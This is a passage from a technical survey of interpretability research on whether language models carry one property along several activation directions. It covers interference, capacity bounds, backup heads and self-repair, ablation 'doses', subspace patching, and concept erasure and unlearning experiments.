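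A component can also avoid interference by changing its weights, as in the example of "cat" and "happy". Garg and colleagues proved that this can work even if each feature's read direction is almost perpendicular to its own write direction and all the write directions are nearly parallel. However, such an arrangement needs long vectors. If no read or write vector can be longer than about 1, features can be read accurately only if each feature's read and write directions nearly coincide and different features' directions are nearly perpendicular. The argument for a second copy is therefore strongest for components with little freedom in how they read, such as an attention head that reads everything it needs through 64 dimensions.

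No published experiment seems to test this argument. A direct test would be to find two components that read the same property along different directions, swap the directions they read along, and check whether each component's errors increase.

### Noise from computing in superposition

Interference matters more when a model computes with overlapping features than when it only stores them. A neuron that should respond to two features also responds slightly to many others and passes the error on. Over dozens of layers, these errors could add up unless the model suppresses them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two theoretical solutions. Hänni and colleagues alternate between computation layers and error-correction layers, while Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage.

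Noise is a good reason for a model to correct errors, but a weak reason for it to store a property twice. Averaging copies could help by reducing independent noise, but a threshold works without copies. For example, if active features have a value of 1 and interference stays below 0.2, a neuron that outputs zero for anything under 0.5 removes all the interference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether real models correct errors like this. A model that does should respond more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equal push along a mixture of features, which looks more like interference. Their test has four steps:

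1. Rotate an activation in layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same.
2. Run the rest of the model and measure how far the activation moves at the second-to-last layer.
3. Find the angle at which this movement passes a threshold. Smaller rotations have little effect.
4. Repeat this for a second direction and for mixtures of the two.

They then fitted the results with the formula

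xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

Here x and y are the parts of the push along the two directions when a mixture reaches the threshold, each as a fraction of the push that its direction needs alone. If p is 2, only the total size of the push matters. If p is larger, mixtures need a bigger push than single directions. A model with p = 2 can't favour more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so it couldn't protect all the features in superposition.

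| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of means for 33 concepts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

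The likely features stand out from the controls, and the result for differences of means held in five other models, but the effect is small. By the formula, an equal mixture of two directions needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push of a single direction, which is 6 percent more for p = 2.42. It would need 41 percent more if the two directions had completely separate thresholds.

Imprecise directions may hide a larger effect. In an artificial network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones. They also accept that the model may be doing something other than correcting errors, such as moving unusual activations back towards the region where activations normally lie.

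Each pair in the main test combined two different concepts, so the test didn't cover copies of one concept. The same method could be used to look for them. If a later component added up two copies, a push along an equal mixture of both directions would need to be only 71 percent as large as a push along either one alone to have the same effect, and p would be 1.

### Correlations in the text

A property can be readable along many directions even if the model never stores it. Suppose a model has no direction for "this text is about winter", but has one each for "snow", "December" and "Christmas". Each is active in 60 percent of winter texts and 20 percent of others, independently of the other two. If half the texts are about winter, the best guess from all three directions is right 77 percent of the time. Ablating one direction lowers this to 74 percent, and ablating two lowers it to 70 percent,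 so the model would look as if it stored winter across several directions.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows how such correlations affect training in a small network that compresses a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage, then rebuilds the list. After training, words that often occur together had overlapping directions. The interference between them is useful because "December" helps to rebuild "Christmas".

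The overlapping arrangement also needs smaller weights, so training that penalises large weights favours it. A network that kept all the words apart and filtered out the interference would have squared weights adding up to about the number of words, here 10,000. If it relied entirely on the correlations, they would add up to only about the number of dimensions, such as 1,000. Groups of related words became less distinct when the network had more dimensions, and reappeared when the experimenters added a penalty on large weights.

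This supports the idea that correlations shape the directions, but it doesn't clearly predict that a property will have more of them. If the directions for "snow", "December" and "Christmas" overlap heavily, ablating their shared part removes much of the information about winter at once. Correlations could therefore concentrate a property in a few directions as easily as spread it over many.

Texts in which the usual clues to winter don't occur together would show whether a model has a separate direction for winter. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas in July", where familiar associations no longer help. A probe that relies on Christmas to detect winter would fail on such texts.

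### More room for many values

Extra dimensions can help a model represent a property with many values even if it stores the property only once, as with the curved character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose the seven weekdays have vectors no longer than 1. Neighbouring days are 0.33 apart if the days are evenly spaced on a line from −1 to 1, and 0.87 apart if they are evenly spaced around a circle. Every day is also easy to pick out on a circle, because each day has the largest projection on its own direction. On a line, only the two days at the ends can have the largest projection.

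Giving each day of the week its own perpendicular unit vector would put every pair of days 1.41 apart, but would use seven dimensions. A curve is a compromise between keeping values distinct and using few dimensions. The character count is the best evidence that models make this compromise.

A circle can also have other causes. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the twelve months lie on a circle in the trained network, but a principal component analysis of the word lists also gives a circle before any training, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. This co-occurrence doesn't explain the character count, because each token has only one count and different counts never occur together. Both cases produce a multi-dimensional feature, so this argument gives no reason to expect redundant copies.

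### What an extra direction costs

The main argument against several directions is that each one uses room other features could have. In February 2026, Garg and colleagues worked out how much room features need. They considered m features of which at most k are active at once, each written along its own vector, and asked how many dimensions a model needs to recover every value to within a fixed error. Leaving out constants, the answer depends on the reader:

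- With any method of reading, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.
- With linear reading, k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

The difference comes from how interference adds up. A linear reader gets the sum of its overlaps with all the other active features. In the worst case the overlaps all have the same sign, so each must be smaller than the allowed error divided by k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so getting the overlap below 1/k takes about k² dimensions. Choosing the directions more carefully can't help much, because Garg and colleagues proved that with too few dimensions, some feature always has at least k overlaps of the same sign that are too large.

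A nonlinear reader can remove the interference by using the fact that few features are active. It searches for the combination of features with the smallest total activity that adds up exactly to h. A single neuron can't do this search, and Garg and colleagues showed that adding a threshold to a linear reader barely changes the number of dimensions it needs.

The number of active features, k, affects these formulas much more than the total number of features, m, which appears only inside a logarithm. If the model stored every property as two copies that could vary independently, both m and k would double. Doubling k multiplies k² by four, so linear reading would need more than four times as many dimensions. If copying just one property raises k from 20 to 21, k² grows by only about 10 percent.

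The k² rule covers every possible combination of features, including very unlucky ones. Vompa showed that for any given combination, about k log m dimensions are enough with high probability if the directions are random, because the overlaps then have random signs and mostly cancel.

Suppose 20 of 100,000 features are active and each reading has to be within 0.5 of the true value. By Vompa's formula, about 2,700 dimensions give a 99 percent chance of meeting that limit for a given combination of active features. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use needs about 74,000 to guarantee it for every combination. With two copies of each feature, Vompa's figure rises to about 5,600. LLaMA 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so by this estimate one copy of each feature would fit and two might not.

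The capacity argument makes it even less likely that Qwen stores a copy of "write code" along each of the 800 steering vectors, since the copies would span 39 percent of the dimensions in its residual stream. The argument is weaker against a few copies of a few important properties, and it doesn't apply to copies that always vary together, because they add up to one longer vector. Nobody knows how many features are active in a real model, so we can't say how scarce its capacity is.

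### When does one shared direction form?

A model has to learn a property in many different contexts, and training may give the property one direction for all of them or several. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) develops a theory of when the directions from different contexts line up. In its example, which uses pictures of shapes, the direction from circle to square can be measured among red shapes and again among blue ones. If the cosine between the two directions is 1, one direction works for both colours.

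The cosine falls below 1 if the activations also depend on the combination of shape and colour. If s is the part of the shift due to shape alone and t is a perpendicular part that reverses with colour, the direction is s + t for red and s − t for blue, and the cosine between them falls as t grows. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements have the same structure.

For a simple linear network, Yang and colleagues calculated the cosine at the end of training as

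cosine = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y))

Here ν_x measures how strong the combination is in the inputs, relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same in the targets the network learns to produce. If either is zero, training ends with a single shared direction. If ν_x is 0.5 and ν_y is 0.08, the cosine is 0.67.

The theory also predicts that the cosine can stay close to 1 for a long time before dropping in networks with small starting weights, and that deeper networks end up with better-aligned directions if the targets are cleaner than the inputs. Small image networks broadly matched both predictions. Language models learn from whatever word happens to come next, so their targets are noisy, and Yang and colleagues note that ν_y may be considerable. If so, we should expect a direction that is partly shared across contexts and partly specific to each one.

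They used a language model to test another prediction, that a layer's nonlinearity makes directions from different contexts less alike. They gave Gemma 4 E2B 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua", for each of 18 language pairs, and subtracted one word's final-layer activation from the other's. The average cosine between these differences was 0.207. When they replaced the nonlinearity in the last MLP with a linear function, the average rose to 0.242, and the cosine increased for all 18 language pairs. The average accuracy of a probe trained on half the word pairs and tested on the other half also rose slightly, from 94.4 to 95.3 percent.

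Each difference also reflects the meanings and spellings of two particular words, which could explain why the cosine is only 0.207. If those word-specific parts are independent, the average of 80 differences would have a cosine of about 0.98 with the shared direction. The high probe accuracy is consistent with this, so Gemma seems to have a common direction for each translation, with a lot of word-specific variation around it. The experiment supports the prediction about nonlinearities, though the gains are small and another change to the same MLP might produce similar ones. It doesn't test how the direction formed during training, or whether there is a second one.

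### Do common properties get more directions?

Some of these arguments imply that common properties should have more directions than rare ones. More components are likely to read a common property, so more of them could benefit from a separate copy. Errors in a common property also affect more predictions, so noise does more harm, and the property has more opportunities to correlate with other features. The argument about curves doesn't imply this, because it depends on how many values a property has. Limited capacity implies that common properties should have fewer directions, since each copy of a common property adds interference to more texts.

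Nobody seems to have compared how many directions models use for common and rare properties. The closest study is *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* by Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025). For each of 25 factual relations, such as a country and its capital, they fitted a linear map from the subject's activation to the answer's and measured how often edits based on that map changed the model's answer as intended. In OLMo models, success correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the subjects and answers occurred together in the training text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the maps worked consistently once a relation's subject-answer pairs averaged about 1,000 joint occurrences. Common relations therefore have better linear maps, but the study doesn't show how many directions the model uses for each relation.

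Near-duplicate latents in a sparse autoencoder can be mistaken for a property stored in several directions. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied more than 600 dictionaries and counted latents as near-duplicates if their decoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7, which means they write along similar directions. They ranked latents by their average share of the total activity. In the median dictionary, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. In one example, a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" were almost never active together, but adding either decoder vector had nearly the same effect on the output. These two latents look more like one direction that the dictionary has divided by context.

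Language is another suggestive case, because every text is written in at least one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that removing a model's main language direction doesn't completely suppress the target language, especially Spanish, and calls the encoding partially redundant. But language is a single property with many values, and the incomplete suppression could have several causes. To test the effect of frequency, researchers would need to compare many common and rare properties, with the same number of values and equally large samples. They would also need to check whether each direction they find has its own effect on the model.

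## What does this do to explanations of circuits?

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. These heads and the connections between them form a circuit, which is the part of a model responsible for one behaviour.

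Researchers usually test whether a component is necessary and whether it is sufficient. If it is necessary, ablating it should make the behaviour worse. If it is sufficient, patching its activation into a run on a different sentence should bring back the original answer.

Wang and colleagues also set three standards for a whole circuit. A faithful circuit does the task about as well as the full model, a complete one leaves out nothing the model uses, and a minimal one includes nothing irrelevant. Their own circuit did not meet the hardest of these standards, partly because the model had more than one way to produce the name.

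### Two paths, either of which is enough

Suppose two heads carry the same information, and a later component computes

output = q + (1 − q)·a

Here q is 1 if the first head works and 0 if it doesn't, and a is the same for the second head. The output is 1 if at least one head works, so this is a logical OR. Ablating the first head gives 0 + 1×1 = 1, and ablating the second gives 1 + 0×0 = 1. Neither ablation changes the output, so both heads look irrelevant. But ablating both gives 0, and restoring either head then brings the output back to 1.

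Other ways of combining two paths give different results:

| How the paths combine | Ablate one | Ablate both | Restore one after both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ablating components one at a time misses both paths of an OR, and restoring them one at a time misses both paths of an AND.

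### Copies in components and copies in directions

Two heads that carry the same property can write it along the same direction. Suppose each adds 1 along v, and a later neuron responds whenever the projection on v exceeds 0.5. Ablating one head leaves a projection of 1, so the neuron still responds. Ablating v stops the response, because no other direction carries the property to the neuron.

Conversely, one head could write a property along two directions, and a later neuron could respond to either. Ablating one direction would then change nothing, but ablating the head would remove both. Researchers therefore can't infer a second direction from a backup head, or a second head from a directional ablation that has no effect.

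### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over much of the copying. The MLPs showed a similar pattern. GPT-2 small still did the task well when the researchers ablated any single MLP except the first, but failed when they ablated all the MLPs after the first.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the predicted token. The total effect is how far that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, which is surprising because ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers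 after it.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more and made late MLPs lower the predicted token's score less than usual. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables units, so training had not directly prepared it for missing parts.

According to later summaries, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributed part of the repair to normalization and part to a few MLP neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. Normalization can contribute to the repair without any component changing its output. If an ablation shortens the residual stream vector from length 10 to length 8, dividing by the length makes every remaining contribution 25 percent larger.

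These studies mostly measure how much each component adds to an answer token's score, which amounts to projecting the component's output onto one direction. They show that several components can push the model towards the same answer, but they don't show that the property occupies several directions earlier in the model.

### Finding the backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for backup components by removing the main ones first. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of ablating each group separately.

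Their method gives every other head the score

growth = effect of ablating the head after the main components are gone − effect of ablating it in the intact model

The effect is the variance of the changes in the next-token scores, with each token weighted by its original probability. In the OR example, the second head has no effect while the first one works, but a large effect once the first stops working. An irrelevant head has no effect in either case. Gong and colleagues use the OR formula to prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. Even gradients fail, because the derivative of the output with respect to *a* is 1 − *q*, which is zero.

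They tested how well different scores ranked the eight known backups above the other 133 heads:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best standard score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct contribution to the correct name's lead | 0.971 |

The last score does best, but it requires knowing the right answer, and it resembles the method researchers first used to find these backups. The growth-in-effect score needs only a list of the main components. Holding the normalization fixed raised its AUROC to 0.983, so normalization doesn't explain the result. The score did depend on having the right list, since removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the AUROC to about 0.40.

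To check that the selected heads produce the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads fixed instead. Adding the eight heads to the circuit also narrowed the gap between the circuit's and the full model's responses to losing the name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24.

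Other results are weaker. The correct name's lead after removing the name movers and the selected heads differed by 0.99 from its lead after removing the name movers and the known backups. A perfect match would give 0, and random heads gave 1.24. In 12 further tests covering four mechanisms, the growth score correlated positively with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. The method is a good way to find candidates, which then need their own tests.

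The same score could rank directions instead of heads, to find one that can stand in for another.

### How far does an ablation push?

Some apparent repair doesn't require a backup. Suppose a head adds 10 to the correct answer's score, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 3. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The difference of 3 looks like repair, although no other component carries the information.

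Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains much of what others have called self-repair. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differ in one fact and asked whether each was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to

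m + λ·(a − a′)/2

where a is a neuron's activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the other statement in the pair, and m is the average of the two. The dose λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the difference between the statements is gone, and −1 when the neuron has the other statement's value.

An ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose which. For example, if an activation is 10 on a true statement and 8 on its false partner, the formula gives 9 + λ for the true statement and 9 − λ for the false one. Setting the activation to zero is then a dose of −9 for the true statement, far beyond the −1 that would match the false one. For the false statement it is a dose of +9, which exaggerates the normal signal instead of removing it. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset is safer, but the dose still varies between pairs. If that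 average is 9 and a pair has activations of 9.4 and 9.2, the dose for the first statement is −3.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much 81 later neurons and other small units contributed to the verdict at each dose. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a sloping straight line between doses of −1 and 1:

contribution = baseline + γ·λ

In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so the contribution rose as the core signal weakened. The researchers call these counterweights. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-task heads that the method could test also fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

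The straight line is good evidence that these units respond gradually instead of switching on after a failure, but it doesn't rule out backups. In the OR formula with a = 1, the second head contributes 1 − q, which is also a straight line with a negative slope. The two differ in the intact model, where a dormant backup contributes nothing and a counterweight like those in Gemma opposes the answer. The known backups in GPT-2 small don't quite fit either description, because Gong and colleagues found that they already made a positive direct contribution.

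The main experiments cover one task at one token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their output weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to other units may be quite different elsewhere. The warning about doses applies more widely, including to directional ablation, which sets every projection to zero.

### A patch that opens an inactive path

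Patching along a direction has its own problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate with a network that copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third coordinate carries x to the output. The first contains x but can't affect the output, and the second is always zero, although a nonzero value there could affect the output.

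Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two coordinates:

1. With input 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1), and its projection on v is 1/√2.
2. With input 5, the activation is (5, 0, 5), and its projection is 5/√2.
3. Giving the first activation the second one's projection means adding 4/√2 times v, or (2, 2, 0).
4. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5.

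The difference in the first coordinate activates the second, which is inactive in every normal run. The patch therefore works perfectly, even though v does not carry x to the output in those runs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched for directions that carry the order of the two names, at a point after the heads that detect the repeated name and before the name movers. In the table, a shift of 100 percent means the patch removes the correct name's average lead.

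| What they patched | Shift towards the other name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in an MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

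The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that can't reach the output, while the residual stream direction loses little. Copying the whole MLP activation shifts the model slightly the wrong way, so the MLP evidently doesn't pass on the order of the names in normal use. An effective direction exists even when the MLP's weights are replaced with random ones.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the copying network's genuine direction, (0, 0, 1), fails the same test. The part of that direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part changes the output from 1 to only 1.8.

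This objection depends on using a vector that is too short. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of exactly 5. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the failure worse, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. The misleading direction then passes too, because its effective part points the same way. This small network therefore can't show whether the test works. The results from GPT-2 are better evidence, especially the failure of the whole-MLP patch.

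Their other objections are stronger. A patch that changes 4.2 percent of answers is weak evidence of any mechanism, though Makelov and colleagues reply that several components normally share this signal. The MLP might also contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and whose effects cancel, and a patch along one of them would stop them from cancelling. That would be a real case of one property in several directions. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair.

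Both groups found a direction in the residual stream that controls the order of the names. In the reply, patching along this direction gave the intended answer about 70 percent of the time. No direction within a single head's output worked at all, and the two most important heads together succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. Many heads therefore build a signal that a patch can control along one direction, which is the opposite of one component writing several copies.

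### Repeated operations or a distributed code?

If ablating any single unit has no effect, but ablating a whole group does harm, the units may either repeat a few operations or share a distributed code. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, July 2026) distinguishes these cases. Oskin trained a 12-layer transformer in which many MLP units compute a product A×B, where A and B lie between 0 and 1. Each unit is active only when both of its inputs are, so it works as a soft "and".

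Ablating one of these units usually had almost no effect on the model's prediction loss, but ablating all of them raised it by 0.65 nats. Oskin then ablated the units one layer at a time and added back an approximation of their combined output that used only r directions. If many units repeat a few operations, a small r should be enough.

In the first layer, four directions restored 95 percent of the effect, with about 180 units for each operation. Restoring that much in the tenth and eleventh layers took about 256 directions. Single units in the first layer closely matched the operations, with correlations above 0.9, but the best correlations in the late layers were between 0.4 and 0.7.

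The first layer therefore has many redundant units but few directions. The late layers look more like a distributed code, but the units in a layer compute many things, so 256 is not the number of directions for one property. It may also overstate how many directions the layer needs. In the eleventh layer, the direction with the most variance restored only 3.7 percent of the effect, so an approximation that adds directions in order of variance would include unimportant ones first. The model has only 125 million parameters, and Oskin trained each version once, so ordinary language models may differ.

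To use this test on a single property, a researcher could restore only the part of the output that changes with that property, then measure the property and the model's behaviour as r grows.

### The circuit behind a probe

The circuit that makes a property readable by a probe may not be the one that produces the next token. For example, a model that reads a toxic quotation in a report might represent the toxicity but continue with the harmless word "removed". In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues traced both kinds of circuit in Gemma-2-2B. They replaced its MLPs with a sparse model of their outputs, which breaks each MLP's computation into features. They then traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the score of the predicted token.

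The table shows what happened when they removed features that appeared in only one of the two circuits, or in both.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Tokens changed | Truth score | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's circuit | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's circuit | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both circuits | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

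The two circuits are largely separate for toxicity, but for truth, most of the score depends on features found in both. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the probe's truth circuit had almost no effect on the truth score.

Some separation is expected, because the researchers chose each group of features for its influence on one target and not the other. A change in every predicted token is also hard to interpret without knowing what removing equally active random features does. And a property that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one. Still, the toxicity results show that an explanation of a probe's score can fail to explain the model's next word.

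### What a circuit claim should report

As with Claude's line breaking, a successful ablation can show that a model uses one copy of a property without ruling out another. When a property may have several carriers, a claim about its circuit should report:

- What the researchers removed (heads, neurons or directions), and at which layers and tokens. A spare head and a spare direction need different tests.
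- What they put in its place, and where that value lies relative to the values for the two answers. Results at several doses are better than one.
- The effects of removing carriers separately and together, and of restoring each one after all have failed. Only the combination of tests can distinguish OR from AND.
- Which other components or directions gain influence after the first removal, and whether holding them at their original values prevents the repair.
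- For a patch along a direction, the effect of patching the whole component, and of patching only the part that later components can read.
- Whether the circuit explains a probe's score or the model's output, and whether a refit test still finds the property after the removal.

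## Can a property be edited if it has several directions?

A researcher who edits a property may have one of three aims: to prevent any probe from detecting it in the activations, to stop the model's output from depending on it, or to change its value, for example so that the model treats a false statement as true. When several directions carry the property, an edit can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others.

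Take the activation (y, y) again, where y is +1 or −1, and suppose a later component adds the two copies and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. For a text with y = 1, the activation is (1, 1), and we could edit it in three ways:

- Ablating the first copy gives (0, 1). The answer is still "yes", and a new probe can read y from the second copy.
- Setting the first copy to −3 gives (−3, 1). The sum is −2, so the answer changes to "no", although the second copy still holds the original value.
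- Ablating both copies gives (0, 0). No probe can read y here, and the component has nothing to go on. But a later layer could still fetch y from another token, and the model would then go on using it.

Deleting the property requires finding both copies, but a large enough change to one copy can change the answer. This depends on how the later component uses the copies. If it output "no" only when both copies were negative, making one negative would not change a "yes" to a "no". If it read only the first copy, ablating that copy would stop the model from using y, but y would still be readable from the second.

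We can't tell from a fall in a probe's accuracy which aim an edit has achieved. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) chose one concept vector for each film review and deleted its direction from the activation that represents the whole review. The accuracy of a sentiment probe fell by 13 percent in Llama 2 7B and by 93 percent in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The RoBERTa probe was then right only 6 percent of the time. With two possible answers, a probe with no information would be right about half the time, so the deletion reversed the reading instead of removing it, and swapping the probe's answers would recover the sentiment. This can happen because the method picks a different direction for each review, so the deletion can depend on the sentiment.

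### How wide should an edit be?

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared narrow and wide deletions in Ouro-2.6B, a transformer that runs its stack of 48 layers four times. They measured how a small change at one layer affects the activation at a later one, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They used this to compute the direction in which a push raises each word's score most. They then deleted the direction of a concept that the answer depended on and counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct.

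| What they deleted in Ouro | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| One concept direction, in passes 2 to 4 | 71% |
| One concept direction, in pass 2 only | 42 of 42 |
| Ten directions, in pass 2 only | 6 of 42 |

Deleting an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer, and deleting the directions of ten random words left 87 to 97 percent of answers correct across the three models in the study. Wang and Reid infer that later passes rebuild a single deleted direction but can't rebuild ten.

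At each layer and token, Wang and Reid chose the ten directions that together best rebuilt the activation. These are not ten copies of one concept, so the wide deletion probably also removed other things that the answer depended on. Deleting ten random words' directions would remove much less of the activation, so this control is weak. The experiment shows that a deletion can look harmless because it is too narrow, but it doesn't show how many directions the concept needs. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, width mattered less. The model kept 72 percent of its answers after the narrow deletion and 64 percent after the wide one.

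Aggressive edits also damage other knowledge. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* measured this damage after permanent changes to a model's weights, using 18 topics such as Harry Potter and the Second World War. Two of the methods, CRISP and RMU, change the MLPs. CRISP trains the model to suppress sparse autoencoder latents that respond to the topic, and RMU trains it to push activations on the topic towards random vectors. The study's own method removes topic-related directions from the embeddings of a few tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in Gemma 2 2B. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 25 percent.

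| Edit | Erased topic, open questions | Erased topic, multiple choice | Similar topics, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP | 2.1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| CRISP and embeddings | 10.1 | 29.2 | 69.1 |
| RMU | 7.3 | 43.4 | 46.0 |
| RMU and embeddings | 12.0 | 29.9 | 63.8 |
| Random noise in the same embeddings | 30.7 | 62.2 | 78.4 |

After RMU alone, the model could hardly produce facts about the topic but still recognised many of them. It also did far worse on similar topics than after random noise was added. Editing the embeddings as well brought multiple-choice accuracy closer to chance and preserved much more knowledge of similar topics, though the model answered a few more open questions about the erased topic. A likely reason is that each edit can be smaller when the model is edited in two places.

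The embeddings also seem to help a model relearn a topic after editing. Llama 3.1 8B models edited with earlier methods recovered to between 70 and 76 percent accuracy after fine-tuning on a few paragraphs about the topic. A version of the new method that edits both the MLPs and the embeddings limited accuracy after fine-tuning to 35 percent.

### Directions change with depth

A direction that carries a property at one layer may be the wrong one to delete a few layers later. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts, such as sentiment and negation, through 29 models. At each layer, Henry computed each concept's difference of means and the separation between texts with and without the concept, which is the distance between the two groups' averages relative to the spread within them. Henry then divided the layers into segments, each around a peak in separation.

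The directions at the start and end of a segment had a mean cosine of 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Sampling error explains little of this difference. Henry estimated a direction twice, from separate halves of the data, and the two estimates had a mean cosine of 0.97 in seven of the models. That check used the layer with the clearest separation, so estimates at the start of a segment are probably noisier, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

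At a cosine of 0.285, deleting the starting direction at the end of the segment would leave 96 percent of the distance between the group averages. This can happen even if the starting direction still carries the property. If the layers in between add a perpendicular part 3.4 times as long as the original part, the sum has a cosine of 0.285 with the starting direction.

Henry next took the direction from the end of a segment, ablated it one layer later if the model had another layer, and measured the separation at the model's last layer. The separation fell by 66.3 percent on average, compared with 0.07 percent for random directions. The average excludes 21 of the 493 combinations of concept and model, mostly from the GPT-2 family, because ablation did not reduce the separation in them. The random directions were unmatched, which makes them a weak control here.

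Later layers may have rebuilt some of the remaining third, but the ablated direction was also slightly wrong. Where a segment ended before the last layer, its final direction had a mean cosine of 0.83 with the next layer's direction. At that angle, the ablation leaves about 56 percent of the distance between the averages before any later layer acts.

Ablating at more sites didn't reliably help. Henry tried every combination of sites for 42 pairs of concept and model, and no single site removed everything. Ablating all the sites together worked less well than ablating the best single site in every case for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, but better in 13 of 16 cases for Qwen2.5-7B. One possible cause is that the first ablation changes the later activations, so Henry's stored directions for the later sites no longer fit. The deepest site was best in 40 of the 42 cases, perhaps only because few layers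 remained to rebuild the concept before the measurement. None of these experiments measured the models' outputs, so they don't show what the models use.

### How later layers rewrite a property

After an edit at one token, attention heads can copy the property back from other tokens. MLPs can recover it from nonlinear traces or recompute it from related information. For example, if a prompt mentions a country shaped like a boot, a model can infer "Italy" again after an edit deletes it.

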